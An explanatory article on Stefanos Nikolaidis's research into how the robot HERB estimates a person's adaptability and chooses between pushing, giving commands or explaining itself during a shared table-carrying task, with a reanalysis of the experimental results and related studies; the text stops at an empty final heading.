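# Stefanos Nikolaidis on when a robot teammate should give commands or explain itself

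## How a robot estimates whether a person will adapt

Human-robot collaboration is the branch of robotics in which people and machines work on the same task, and much of it concerns who follows whom. Stefanos Nikolaidis and his co-authors study that question with a simple task in which a person and HERB, a mobile robot that handles objects on its own, carry a table out of a room. They can turn the table so that HERB faces either the door or the room. HERB's sensor points forward, so it can see the exit only when it faces the door. The person doesn't know this and may start turning the table the other way. If the two push in opposite directions, the table doesn't move.

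Either HERB or the person has to give way. HERB can keep pushing or yield, and in a method that Nikolaidis and three colleagues published in 2018, it can also speak, either to give a command or to explain itself. Its choice depends on how likely this person is to change course, which it has to estimate during the carry from a handful of moves.

Nikolaidis is an associate professor of computer science at the University of Southern California, where he holds the Fluor Early Career Chair in Engineering, according to USC's *Faculty Directory*. In his doctoral thesis, *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017), he argued that robots should be equal partners that guide people towards better ways of working. Many earlier studies had treated the robot as the follower of a human leader.

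In the leader-follower view, the robot tries to maximise the person's reward, so whatever the person prefers counts as success. A robot that is an equal partner has its own reward, because it may have information that the person lacks. "Equal" is slightly generous, since the designers decide in advance which goal is better and HERB starts every carry by pushing towards it. If the partnership is equal at all, it is because HERB will sometimes give in.

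A robot that always insisted would get the table out of the room the right way round every time, since the table can't move otherwise. But *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Kwon and colleagues, 2017) describes pilot studies in which several participants wanted to impose their own preference. When the robot never adapted, people lost trust in it and hesitated to work with it again. Always yielding avoids this conflict, but the robot then leaves the room without a view of the door. Nikolaidis had himself worked on a method with the same weakness, cross-training, in which the person and the robot swap roles so that the robot can learn what the person wants. The robot can learn the person's preference very well, but it has no way to judge whether that preference is good.

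The obvious compromise is to insist with people who will come round and yield to those who won't. That requires telling them apart.

### Modes, memory and adaptability

In 2016, Nikolaidis, Kuznetsov and colleagues proposed a model of the person for this purpose, the Bounded-Memory Adaptation Model, in *Formalizing Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation*. The model is based on modes, which are ways of completing the task, such as rotating the table clockwise. A person or robot follows one mode until they switch to another. The table task has two modes, one for each final position.

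When the person's mode and the robot's mode conflict, the person may switch to the robot's mode at the next step. The probability of switching is the person's adaptability, written α. A person with α = 1 switches after one disagreement, a person with α = 0 never switches, and a person with α = 0.25 has a one-in-four chance of switching after each disagreement.

"Bounded memory" means the model assumes that people judge the robot's mode from only the last k steps, taking it to be the one the robot followed most often in that window. The idea comes from Herbert Simon's bounded rationality, which holds that people rarely have the time or mental capacity to make perfectly rational decisions. Keeping k small also keeps the computation manageable, because the number of situations the robot has to plan for grows exponentially with k.

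If k is too low, the robot can misjudge a person's adaptability. Nikolaidis and his colleagues ran a pilot study of 30 people with k = 1. In 23% of the runs, the person and HERB gave way at the same time and so still disagreed, like two pedestrians who keep stepping aside in the same direction. The person then went back to their original plan. HERB had been following that plan one step earlier, so with a one-step memory it counted the return as a sign of adaptability, when it was closer to the opposite. Some participants were strongly dissatisfied. The main experiments used k = 3, which fitted people's behaviour in this task well enough.

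### From disagreement to belief, and from belief to action

The robot can observe where the table is and which way each teammate has been pushing, but it can't observe α. Planning with this mix of observable and hidden information calls for a mixed-observability Markov decision process (MOMDP).

A Markov decision process describes a task as a set of states, the actions available in each, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a reward for reaching good states. In the partially observable version (POMDP), the robot doesn't know which state it is in, so it has to plan with a probability for each possible state, which quickly takes a lot of computation. In *POMDPs for robotic tasks with mixed observability*, Ong, Png and colleagues pointed out that a robot usually knows part of its state exactly, and they separated that part from the rest so that the robot needs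 probabilities only for the hidden part.

For the table task, the visible part of the state is the table's angle and both partners' modes over the last three steps, which gives 734 combinations. The hidden part is α, which the researchers restricted to five values (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1). The problem therefore has 3,670 states, which is small by the standards of the field.

The robot's belief is a probability for each of the five values. After each move by the person it applies Bayes' rule:

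b′(α) = η · P(what the person just did | α) · b(α)

Here b is the old belief, b′ the new one, and η a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. A value of α gains weight if it made the person's latest move likely. Suppose HERB starts with all five values equally probable and the two have just disagreed. If the person pushes the same way again, the middle term is 1 − α, and if they switch, it is α. Leaving aside a small allowance for random behaviour, the arithmetic goes like this:

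| | α = 0 | α = 0.25 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.75 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting belief | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Person insists once | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 0% |
| Person insists twice | 53% | 30% | 13% | 3% | 0% |
| Person switches at the first chance | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |

After two refusals, the robot assigns a probability of more than one half to the person never adapting. In the researchers' simulations, HERB gives way to a person with α = 0 at around the same point. Once the partners agree, the robot's belief stops changing, because their agreement doesn't show who would have yielded.

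A solver works out ahead of time which action has the highest expected reward for each combination of visible state and belief. Its solution is approximate because an exact one is infeasible to compute. During the carry, the robot only has to look up its action, watch the person's response, update the belief and repeat. Pushing in a direction the person thinks is wrong may therefore move the table towards the better goal, and it also tests whether the person will adapt.

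How long the robot tests a person depends on how much it stands to gain or lose. In the thesis, Nikolaidis gives each goal a reward and each disagreement a penalty. If the better goal is worth far more than the other and the penalty is close to zero, the robot insists forever. If the penalty is very large, it always yields. α matters only between these extremes. Even without a penalty, delay lowers the robot's reward, because the model discounts later rewards. In later simulations with speech, Nikolaidis and colleagues set the rewards at 20 and 15 and reduced them by a tenth for every step of waiting. The better goal is then worth 18 after one lost step, 16.2 after two and 14.6 after three. If both goals are equally far away, HERB earns more by holding out when the person gives in within two lost steps. Otherwise it would have done better to yield at once.

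This calculation doesn't include trust. In the table experiments, the reward was positive at the two goals and zero everywhere else, so the robot gave way to stubborn people because waiting for them to adapt wasted time. Whether giving way also preserves trust has to be tested empirically.

### The experiments without speech

*Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa, 2017) gives the fullest account of the tests. The experimenters recruited participants through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. Participants clicked buttons to rotate the table and watched videos of the result, rather than lifting a real one. To make the worse goal look closer, the experimenters told them that the table was already turned slightly towards it, and they dropped anyone who preferred HERB's goal from the start. That left 69 people in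 three groups. One group worked with a robot that never yielded (the Fixed condition), one with the adaptive robot described above (Mutual-adaptation), and one with a robot that had learned their preference through cross-training.

With the adaptive robot, 13 of 23 participants (57%) ended up at the better goal, compared with 6 of 23 (26%) after cross-training (p = 0.036). The effect is large but rests on a difference of seven people. Everyone in the Fixed group adapted because they had no other way to finish.

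The evidence that adapting increased trust is weak. On a five-point scale, people agreed more strongly that HERB was trustworthy when it adapted than when it never yielded, but the difference was barely significant (p = 0.048) and would no longer be significant after correcting for the three statements tested. People were also no more satisfied and didn't feel that the collaboration had gone better. Trust in the adaptive robot was no more than half a point lower than trust in the cross-trained robot, which simply learned to obey, and this result remained significant after correction. Without speaking, the adaptive robot persuaded more than twice as many people as the cross-trained one, with no visible loss of trust.

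Participants' comments fit the numbers. One person who resisted the Fixed robot called it "stubborn", and another complained that it couldn't adapt to their efforts. People who resisted the adaptive robot said it "understood which way I wanted to go". Several of those who gave in made up excuses for HERB, for instance that it probably couldn't move backwards.

A study of 51 people using a physical robot gives some support. Participants used a joystick to steer an assistive arm towards one of two bottles, while the robot had reason to prefer the other. The arm first moved straight ahead between them to test whether the person would follow. Nikolaidis, Forlizzi and colleagues (2017), in *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration*, a short paper with the same title as the thesis, report the same pattern as for the table. This robot performed better than one that only followed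 the person, with comparable trust. A robot that always went for its own bottle performed best but lost trust.

All of this assumes that the robot is right. In the table task, the researchers assumed that facing the door was better, and nothing on the screen could have shown participants that it was.

### Is adaptability a trait?

The model treats α as fixed for each person, at least for the length of a task. If α also stays the same across tasks, a household robot could learn it once and use it for every chore.

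The researchers first checked whether people behave the same way when they repeat the task. In a further experiment, 43 people carried the table in two rounds, and the researchers reset HERB's belief in between so that it would try to persuade everyone again. The share who followed the robot's goal barely changed, from 47% in the first round to 53% in the second. Willingness to adapt looks like a trait, since everyone who adapted in the first round kept to the better goal in the second, and only 13% of those who had insisted on their own goal switched.

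People who had insisted trusted HERB more after the first round than before it, and the researchers had expected this extra trust to make them more willing to follow. They had some reason to expect this, since people who started out with more trust in the robot and less confidence in themselves had been more likely to adapt. But those who had insisted did not become more willing to follow. They had also become more confident in their own ability, which was reasonable because their way of doing the task had just worked.

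The second check used a different task, in which a person and a robot meet in a hallway and must pass on opposite sides. The researchers asked each participant which side they preferred and then had HERB aim for the same one. When 65 people did only this task, 48% gave way. Another 58 people did the table task first. Of those who had insisted on their own way with the table, 79% insisted again in the hallway, while only 50% of those who had adapted did so again.

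Behaviour with the table predicted behaviour in the hallway (p = 0.021), but only weakly, explaining about 12% of the variation. A record of insisting was more informative than a record of adapting. Only 21% of people who had insisted at the table adapted in the hallway. Among those who had adapted at the table, 50% did so again, almost the same as the 48% found among people who had never met HERB. If α were purely a trait, people who had already adapted should have done so more often than newcomers, and the adapters and insisters together should have averaged about 48%. Any plausible mix of 50% and 21% is well below that. The newcomers were a separate sample, and neither sample was large, but doing the table task first seems to have made people less willing to give way overall.

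Their explanations suggest why. Everyone who had insisted with the table had watched HERB back down, and one wrote, "I knew that the robot would change if I stood my ground." People who had adapted had never seen it yield. Of those who adapted with the table and then insisted in the hallway, 29% said they were on the correct side because one should walk on the right. Nikolaidis proposed that people become less adaptable the more adaptable they take the robot to be, but left the idea for later work to test. If he is right, α depends partly on the robot's own policy, and a robot that yields to preserve trust also teaches people to insist.

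Later research also suggests that a person's willingness to adapt to a robot can change, though not always in the same direction. *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2025) describes online and in-person studies of methods that, like this one, rely on a fixed model of the person. These methods influenced people as intended for a handful of interactions, then failed as people adapted to the robot. In *How Does Delegation in Social Interaction Evolve Over Time?* (2026), blind people used a guide robot over repeated sessions. One participant at first refused to let the robot deal with bystanders, but became more willing with experience and found it better than they were at asking people to move.

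A constant α is probably harmless for a single carry of a few steps. Nikolaidis keeps it constant in the thesis until he lets the robot speak, and even then only a remark by the robot about its own reasoning can change it.

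## How the robot chooses between pushing, commanding and explaining

When HERB pushes against its partner, the partner has to guess why the table is stuck. HERB may be aiming for the other goal, or it may have broken down. Speech makes the robot's intention clearer, so Nikolaidis and colleagues let HERB give commands or explain itself.

With a verbal command, HERB asks the person to take a specific action, as in "Let's rotate the table clockwise." With a state-conveying action, HERB tells the person something about its knowledge or reasoning without asking for a particular action. The researchers first tried "I think I know the best way of doing the task" and later a concrete explanation, "I need to be able to see the door with my forward-facing camera." They wrote every sentence in advance, so HERB only has to decide when to speak.

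### What each utterance does in the model

After HERB gives a command, a person who disagrees with it switches to its mode with probability c, which is called their compliance. The researchers kept compliance separate from adaptability because earlier studies had found that teams behave differently depending on how they communicate. A person who resists HERB's push may still follow its command.

HERB now needs a belief about both numbers. With five possible values for each there are 25 combinations, and HERB updates their probabilities with the same rule as before:

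b′(α, c) = η · P(what the person just did | α, c, B) · b(α, c)

The new flag B equals 1 if HERB's last action was a command and 0 if it was a push. When B = 1, the person switches with probability c and insists with probability 1 − c. When B = 0, these probabilities are α and 1 − α. HERB needs the flag to distinguish between a person who resists a push and one who ignores a command, since both turn the table in the wrong direction.

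HERB learns about one of the two numbers from each response. The researchers also estimated the starting probabilities for α and c separately. If HERB treats the two numbers as independent, it will consider a person who has resisted three pushes exactly as likely to obey a command as someone it has just met. Commands then remain worth trying, but the assumption is doubtful, since some people are probably stubborn about both pushes and commands.

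A state-conveying action enters the mathematics somewhere else. It doesn't point to a mode, so there is nothing for the person to obey. Instead it may change the person, moving their adaptability from α to a new value α′ with probability T(α, α′), which is called the transition function. Leaving c aside, the update becomes:

b′(α′) = η · Σ T(α, α′) · P(what the person just did | α) · b(α)

The sum runs over the old values of α. HERB weights each old value by how well it fits the person's latest move, then shifts that weight to the new values. A push doesn't change α, so the formula reduces to the earlier one. A command therefore gives HERB one chance to get the person to switch, while a successful explanation improves its odds on every later push.

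The full equation has a second transition function for c, because an explanation might also make people more willing to follow commands. The researchers left estimating this function for future work. HERB's planner decided when to speak, but the experimenters never gave it both kinds of speech at once, so the function would have made no difference to their experiments. HERB could push and command under the Compliance policy, push and explain under the State-Conveying policy, and only push under the Baseline policy.

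### Where the numbers came from

To get realistic starting beliefs, the researchers ran the table task online with a robot that never gave way. In one condition, a participant who turned the table the wrong way saw a notice that they and the robot had tried to go in different directions. In the other, HERB asked them to turn it the opposite way. The estimates are simple ratios:

- adaptability = number of switches to the robot's mode ÷ number of disagreements
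- compliance = number of switches to the robot's mode ÷ number of commands

The researchers rounded the results to the five allowed values and used the share of people at each one as HERB's starting belief. Most people switched at the first command, so HERB initially rates commands as more effective than pushes.

Both estimates are probably too high. The table moved only towards HERB's goal, so everyone who finished had to give in eventually. Someone who gave in at the fourth disagreement scored 0.25, but if HERB could have yielded, they might have held out until it did. The table also stuck in the condition with commands, so c measures the effect of a command combined with a blocked push. That matters less, because HERB usually pushes before it speaks.

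The transition function came from another study, in which people carried the table twice. HERB was silent in the first round and opened the second with "I think I know the best way of doing the task." The researchers estimated each person's adaptability in both rounds and counted how people had moved:

T(α, α′) = people near α in round one who had α′ in round two ÷ all people near α in round one

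"Near" means within 0.25. The researchers pooled neighbouring values because only one person scored 0.75. The row for people who never adapted therefore also includes people who scored 0.25, which may make the most stubborn people look easier to persuade than they were.

Adaptability rose sharply between the rounds (F(1, 39) = 45.59, p < 0.001), and most people ended up at α = 1. The sentence was least reliable with the people who started low, whom it was meant to persuade. In their 2017 preprint, Nikolaidis and colleagues report that some of them stayed low, while people who started at 0.5 or above became very adaptable.

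No control group did the second round without hearing the sentence, so practice could explain part of the change. It probably can't explain all of it, because in the earlier experiment with a silent robot, the share of people who followed HERB barely changed between rounds.

A bigger problem is that the researchers had HERB aim in round two for whichever goal the pair had not reached in round one. With people who had adapted, HERB said it knew the best way and then pushed towards the goal they had originally wanted, which the researchers counted as the worse one. People who had insisted faced the same demand they had already refused. Much of the pattern could have appeared even if HERB had said nothing.

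### When another attempt is worth a step

This simplified calculation is not from the paper. Suppose HERB and its partner have disagreed and both goals are equally far away. HERB can yield now, or make one more attempt, which takes one time step, and yield if that fails. The goals are worth 20 and 15 as before, less a tenth for each step of delay.

Yielding now is worth 15. If the person switches with probability p, one more attempt is worth 0.9 × (20p + 15(1 − p)), which simplifies to 0.9(15 + 5p). This exceeds 15 when p is greater than one third.

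Now suppose HERB starts with all five values equally probable for both α and c, so the average of each is 0.5. After one refusal, the average of the number HERB tested falls to 0.25.

| What HERB is considering | Chance of a switch | Value of trying | Value of yielding |
|---|---|---|---|
| A first push | 0.50 | 15.75 | 15 |
| Another push after one refusal | 0.25 | 14.63 | 15 |
| A first command to the same person | 0.50 | 15.75 | 15 |
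| Another command after one refusal | 0.25 | 14.63 | 15 |

HERB should push first, give a command if the person refuses, and yield if the person refuses again. After one refusal, pushing is no longer worthwhile, but HERB has not yet tried a command. Commands look better with the learned starting belief than they do here. If average compliance were 0.8, a first command would be worth 17.1.

An explanation is harder to justify, because it takes one step to say and HERB still has to push afterwards. HERB should explain only if 0.81(15 + 5α′) is more than 15, which requires average adaptability after the explanation, α′, to be above 0.70. After one refusal it was 0.25, so the explanation would have to nearly triple it. According to the learned transition function, HERB's sentence can raise adaptability by about that much. The weaknesses of the before-and-after study matter here because, if the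 true effect is much smaller, HERB will explain itself to people when it would do better to give in.

The full planner looks further ahead than one attempt. Nikolaidis and colleagues illustrate its behaviour with five simulated users:

| User | Policy | α | c | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Compliance | 1 | 1 | Switches after disagreeing, so HERB never needs to speak |
| 2 | Compliance | 0 | 0 | Insists and ignores a command, so HERB yields |
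| 3 | Compliance | 0 | 1 | Insists at first, then follows a command |
| 4 | State-Conveying | 0 at first | not used | Insists, becomes more adaptable after HERB's statement, then switches |
| 5 | Baseline | 0 | not used | Insists, and HERB yields without speaking |

Users 3 and 5 are equally unresponsive to a push. The carry ends differently because HERB can also give commands, and User 3 obeys them. A robot that could only push would treat both users the same and give up on both.

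These runs show that the planner acts sensibly if people behave as the model assumes, but they can't show whether people do. User 4, for example, changes their mind because the simulation has a rule that lets the sentence raise α.

In the model, speaking also sets HERB back by only one time step, even though Nikolaidis and colleagues review research showing that talking takes mental effort from both speaker and listener. They describe HERB as giving way to User 2 to keep that user's trust, but the reward doesn't include trust. A command that gets the table turned therefore scores the same whether the person welcomes it or is annoyed by it.

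### Putting a price on interruption

*Decision-Making for Bidirectional Communication in Sequential Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks* (Unhelkar, Li and Shah, 2020) presents CommPlan, a planner that addresses several of these gaps. In the paper's task, a robot arm pours juice in a kitchen while a person makes sandwiches, and the two can't use the same spot at the same time. The robot can announce what it is about to do, ask "Where are you going?", or ask the person to make the next sandwich in a particular place. A single policy chooses among all of these options, whereas HERB's options were never combined in one policy.

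CommPlan penalizes the robot for interrupting. With the values Unhelkar and colleagues chose, the penalty for a message sent t seconds after the previous one is 15^(1 − t/3) points for the first three seconds, and one point after that. Speaking again immediately loses 15 points, while waiting a second and a half reduces the loss to about 4. The developer can also set a larger penalty for commands than for suggestions if the robot is supposed to be polite.

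In the model, compliance depends on the message and the situation, which is more realistic than using a single compliance probability c for every command. Asking someone to make a sandwich somewhere else has no effect unless they are at the pantry, where the ingredients are. An announcement has its own probability of making the person avoid the spot the robot is heading for.

But the developers set these probabilities by hand. They had recorded only three people doing the task, all without communication, and they used the same values for every participant. CommPlan keeps a running estimate of where the person is going, but it doesn't estimate whether that particular person tends to follow commands, as HERB did with c. It also has no real counterpart to the concrete explanation, since the robot announces what it will do but not why.

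Fifteen people worked with three versions of the robot. The score penalised time and collisions, so all the totals are negative, and totals closer to zero are better.

| Robot | Average score | Time (seconds) | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommPlan | −236.4 | 88.4 | 5.4 |
| Silent | −292.2 | 95.4 | 0 |
| Hand-written speaking rules | −312.2 | 98.7 | 4.4 |

CommPlan scored significantly better than the other two. The differences in time and in participants' ratings were not significant. The robot with hand-written rules had the worst average, below the one that never spoke, so being able to talk doesn't help by itself.

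In MIT CSAIL's *Teaching robots workplace etiquette*, a news article about the work, Li compares many hand-written policies to "a co-worker who keeps bugging you on Slack". But CommPlan's robot sent one more message per task than the robot with a hand-written policy, so excessive messaging can't be the whole explanation here. CommPlan's robot must have chosen better moments or better messages, though it sometimes repeated itself. Unhelkar and colleagues also found the penalty for speaking harder to specify as they gave the robot more things to say.

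### Language models and the decision to speak

Language models have since made it easy for a robot to produce its own sentences, so deciding when to stay quiet matters more. In *From Assumptions to Actions*, Seo, Lim and colleagues (2026) have a language model list its assumptions about a household task and score each possible action. The score is the probability that the assumptions hold, multiplied by the expected progress, minus a penalty that grows with the distance walked or the length of the message. Speaking therefore has to score higher than alternatives such as going to look.

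Twelve people tried three versions of this agent in a simulated home. They needed 72.42 steps on average when it spoke selectively, 75.67 when it never spoke, and 114.25 when it had to speak before every physical action. Constant talk was clearly harmful, but selective talk saved only about three steps over silence. The ratings are stronger evidence for speaking. People rated the selective agent significantly higher than the silent one for trust and for acting in line with their intentions, and significantly higher than the one that spoke before every action for usefulness and efficiency. One participant said that working with the silent agent was convenient but "did not feel like collaboration".

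*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a rule much closer to the sum above. A software agent compares the expected result of acting now with the expected result after asking the user a question, and asks only if the improvement outweighs the burden of interrupting. In tests on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choices and online shopping, this rule matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. The agent asks to find out what the user wants or knows, whereas HERB speaks because it has already decided that the person's plan is worse.

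Uncertainty alone would be a poor reason for HERB to speak. Groholski, Gu and Gopalan (2026), in *Dynamic Task Allocation with Dialogue*, describe an agent that sends a message whenever its belief about who is doing which job becomes too uncertain. In a simulated kitchen, this helped when the agents couldn't see everything and made little difference when they could. If HERB spoke only when it was unsure about α, it would stop speaking as it became certain that a person would never respond to pushing, which is exactly when a command is worth trying. Groholski and colleagues also assume that messages carry no penalty, and even planners that penalize speech leave a lot out. *Robots That Take Initiative* (2026) lists the burdens of answering a robot's questions, teaching it and supervising it when one doesn't trust it, and notes that existing work models only some of them.

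*Mixed-Initiative Dialog for Human-Robot Collaborative Manipulation* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the closest modern counterpart to HERB's compliance estimate. A mobile robot shares household jobs with a person, and either of them can propose who does what. A language model uses the conversation so far to estimate the probability that the person will agree to help with a step. The planner divides the effort the step would take the person by this probability, so a step they have a 50% chance of accepting counts as twice the effort. Unlike c, the estimate can change during the task as the person becomes more or less willing.

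Eighteen people tried this robot and one controlled by a language model alone. The first completed 78% of the tasks and the second 28%. The gap was due partly to the first robot's better conversation and partly to the second robot repeatedly assigning itself steps it was physically unable to do, because it didn't account for its own limits. The first robot also got people to do more of the work, 40% of the steps instead of 18%.

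The dialogue seems to have made people more willing to help. Acceptance of the first robot's requests rose from 55% to 86%, and of the other robot's from 70% to 75%. In one exchange, the robot asked a participant to cut open a package, and the participant told it to do it itself. The robot replied that it could fetch the scissors but couldn't open the package, and the participant agreed to do it. HERB could not have had this conversation, because it had no way to hear an objection and no policy that let it combine a request with a reason.

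## Which utterances changed people's plans

Simulated users behave as the model assumes, so Nikolaidis and colleagues also tested the three policies on people. They recruited 200 participants in the United States through Mechanical Turk and paid them 50 cents each. They kept 151 after excluding those who had preferred HERB's goal from the start, failed an attention check or left incomplete data.

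They randomly assigned participants to one of three policies: Baseline (pushes only), Compliance (pushes and commands) or State-Conveying (pushes and the sentence "I think I know the best way of doing the task").

The rest of the set-up, including the buttons, videos and nudge towards the worse goal, was the same as in the earlier online experiments. Everyone did the task twice.

The main measure was the adaptation rate, the share of participants in a condition who changed from their preferred goal to the robot's. It was 60% in the Baseline condition, 79% in the State-Conveying condition and 100% in the Compliance condition. A chi-square test found that the rates differed across conditions by more than chance would readily explain (χ²(2, N = 151) = 23.06, p < 0.001). In pairwise comparisons, corrected for running several tests, the adaptation rate was higher with commands than with silence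 (p < 0.001) or with the statement about knowing the best way (p = 0.003).

The researchers had predicted that the statement would also work better than silence, but the difference between 79% and 60% was not significant after correcting for three comparisons, which raised the p-value from about 0.04 to about 0.12. The statement may well have helped, and a gain of 19 percentage points would be useful if real, but the experiment was too small to tell.

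Even the 100% may overstate how persuasive the commands were. A policy that persuades 94% of people in the long run would persuade everyone in a group of 47 about one time in eighteen. Nikolaidis and colleagues also don't report how many of the 49 people they dropped came from each condition. Anyone irritated enough by the commands to close the browser would have left incomplete data and not been counted. The three groups ended up similar in size, so this probably didn't happen often.

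### Two attempts at a better explanation

The researchers suspected that "I think" had made HERB sound unsure, so they reran the State-Conveying condition with 52 new people and the sentence "I know the best way of doing the task". This time 90% adapted, which is not significantly above 79% (p ≈ 0.11).

Then they had HERB give another 52 people the concrete explanation about its camera, and 94% adapted. This time the difference from the original 79% was significant (χ²(1, N = 105) = 5.10, p = 0.024).

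| What HERB could say | People who adapted | Adaptation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 31 of 51 | 60% |
| "I think I know the best way of doing the task" | 42 of 53 | 79% |
| "I know the best way of doing the task" | 47 of 52 | 90% |
| "I need to be able to see the door with my forward-facing camera" | 49 of 52 | 94% |
| "Let's rotate the table clockwise" | 47 of 47 | 100% |

The researchers published percentages, and the head counts in the table are the ones that fit those percentages and reproduce their chi-square values. (31 of 51 is closer to 61%.)

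The last study changed the paper's conclusion. The preprint that Nikolaidis and colleagues posted in 2017 covers only the main experiment and the first follow-up, and mentions the camera just as an example of a more informative sentence worth trying. In it, they concluded that telling people why the robot acts as it does is less effective than a command. In the 2018 version, they limited this conclusion to "some of the why actions", namely the ones that give no actual reason. In both versions they advised designers to be judicious about having robots explain themselves, but the 2018 advice is mostly about how much detail to include. The preprint also wrongly gives 151 as the number of people recruited, when it was the number left after exclusions.

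### How much the reason added

The counts in the 2018 paper don't strongly support the conclusion that a real reason works and a bare claim to know best doesn't. The results for "I know the best way" and the concrete explanation differ by two people, 47 against 49 of 52 in each group. Nikolaidis and colleagues didn't test that pair, but the same chi-square test gives p = 0.46.

The concrete explanation's advantage was significant because the researchers compared it with the weakest of the three sentences. Of the 105 people who heard either of the two bare claims, 89 adapted (85%), and the explanation's advantage over this pooled group is not significant (p = 0.09). After the more confident bare claim, 90% of people adapted, compared with 60% when the robot said nothing. The paper doesn't report this comparison either, but the counts give p < 0.001. So "I know the best way" probably did change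 people's plans, even though it gives no reason.

The researchers also didn't compare the concrete explanation with the command. The two differed by three people out of 99, and Fisher's exact test, which suits such small numbers, gives p = 0.24. The paper calls commands the most effective form of communication, and they did have the highest rate, but the data don't show that they work better than a good explanation.

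Both follow-ups reused the original State-Conveying group as their comparison. If that group of 53 happened to include a few unusually stubborn people, both new sentences would look more effective than they are. If two more people in it had adapted, the p-value for the concrete explanation would have risen from 0.024 to 0.07. The new participants also came later, so random assignment didn't make the groups comparable as it did in the main experiment. The explanation may still have worked, but these problems make it hard to tell how much of the effect came from mentioning the camera and how much from HERB saying anything with confidence.

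### The policy and the sentence

The adaptation rates are for whole policies, so they include people who switched after the first disagreement, before HERB would have spoken in any condition. The effect of the words themselves is therefore larger than the table suggests. If, for illustration, 40% of people in every condition switched at once, then about a third of the rest would have switched when HERB stayed silent, about two thirds when it said "I think I know the best way", and all of them when it gave the command. The paper doesn't report the actual share who switched at once.

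However, some people may have given in because the talking robots held out longer than the silent one. In the simulations, HERB speaks at about the point where a silent robot would give way, then waits for a response. A silent robot that kept pushing for one or two more steps would have been a useful fourth condition. Extra persistence is unlikely to explain a gap of 40 points, but it could explain part of the smaller gap between silence and the first statement.

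### What counts as a command

"Let's rotate the table clockwise" is more a proposal from one teammate to another than a command. People might have responded much worse to "Turn the table clockwise." The 100% result is therefore good evidence that polite, specific requests work, but weak evidence about orders.

The request also names an action, which "I think I know the best way" doesn't. *Effective Explanations Support Planning Under Uncertainty* (2026) judges an explanation of how to do something by whether it helps the listener make the right decision. By that standard, HERB's first statement is nearly useless, because it doesn't tell the listener what the best way is or why it's best. The concrete explanation is better because people can work out from it which way HERB has to face.

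But the task has only two directions, and HERB had already blocked one of them before it spoke, so participants could guess what it wanted. They can't have learned much from the word "clockwise". The request may have worked mainly because it made clear that HERB was asking for something and wasn't just stuck.

The experiment therefore compared a request alone with reasons alone. No participant heard the two combined, as in "Let's rotate the table clockwise so that I can see the door". In *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025), a study that used imagined kitchen scenes, people wanted an explanation more often when a robot's action surprised them, and they preferred short explanations that gave both the robot's intention and the reason for it.

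Participants also had little to lose by agreeing with HERB. They got their 50 cents whichever way the table left the room, they didn't have to lift anything, and switching ended the deadlock at once. They had chosen their preferred goal only minutes earlier, after the experimenters gave them a hint about the table's starting angle. With a real table, letting HERB face the door would probably have meant walking out backwards, and some people might have needed a better reason to do that than HERB saying "let's".

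### Reasons in cars and evacuations

Research on cars had given Nikolaidis and colleagues some reason to expect more from explanations. Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014), in *Why did my car just do that?*, put 64 students in a driving simulator. The car braked by itself when something appeared in the road. Depending on their group, drivers heard a voice warn "Car is braking" (a "how" message), "Obstacle ahead" (a "why" message), or both, or they heard no message.

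Students who heard only the "how" message, "Car is braking", drove worst, running over the edge of the road 2.81 times on average. Those who heard both messages drove best, averaging 1.06 times, but felt worst about the drive. Those who heard only the "why" message found the drive most pleasant, but the message made no difference to lane-keeping compared with silence. Nikolaidis and colleagues repeat the abstract's claim that "why" messages improved driving, but this is true only in comparison with the "how" message. The messages had no significant effect on the other safety measures, including collisions and speeding.

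Nikolaidis and colleagues give two reasons why explanations worked better in the car than in the table task. A driver can see the obstacle, whereas HERB's partner can't check whether HERB knows best. The right response is also clear when driving, while in the table task people are unsure and disagree with the robot. The first reason is plausible for "I think I know the best way", but participants couldn't check the claim about the camera either, and 94% of them adapted.

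A simpler answer is that the results don't conflict, because the two studies used "how" for different kinds of sentence. "Car is braking" describes the car's action and doesn't ask the driver to do anything. The equivalent for HERB would be "I am turning the table clockwise", which it never said. Koo and colleagues suspect that their "how" message encouraged drivers to leave the driving to the car. A request does the opposite, because it gives the listener something to do.

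In *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration*, Fernandes and Sardinha (2026) tested announcements closer to "Car is braking". An AI teammate in a cooperative cooking game announced its current job, such as fetching an onion. Among 38 people, neither written nor spoken announcements significantly improved the team's performance.

A simulated evacuation from 2020 more closely resembles the table experiment. In *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues had a robot lead participants through a virtual office to a meeting room by an obviously bad route, including a figure of eight around some cubicles. When an alarm then went off, participants had to choose between following a crowd that ran one way and following the robot, which pointed the other way.

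| The robot's message | People who followed it |
|---|---|
| None | 12% |
| "Excuse me, would you like to follow me?" | 22% |
| The same, "because I am a robot" | 25% |
| The same, "because I am an emergency robot" | 32% |
| The same, "because I know the closest exit" | 44% |

About 60 people saw each message, and the figure for no message comes from an earlier experiment. The last two messages each changed significantly more people's plans than no message did, and "I know the closest exit" changed significantly more than the bare request (p = 0.018). The smaller differences could be due to chance.

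This utterance combined a request with a reason, which HERB never did, and it doubled the number of people who followed. The reason closely resembles "I know the best way of doing the task". People in the simulation couldn't check it, and the robot had just got lost on the way to a meeting room. An unverifiable claim to know something can evidently persuade people, at least if it's about something they badly want to know.

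More detail didn't help. In a second experiment, the robot gave a long message about where the emergency was, how it had learned the exits and how it would use its camera to find a clear one. The long message was followed by 39% of people, compared with 42% for the short version. It also added about seven seconds to the evacuation.

Even the best message persuaded fewer than half of the participants, a far smaller share than any version of HERB persuaded. This robot had already made a mistake, and people could ignore it and run after the crowd, whereas HERB's partner couldn't turn the table alone.

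### Instructions and reasons in newer experiments

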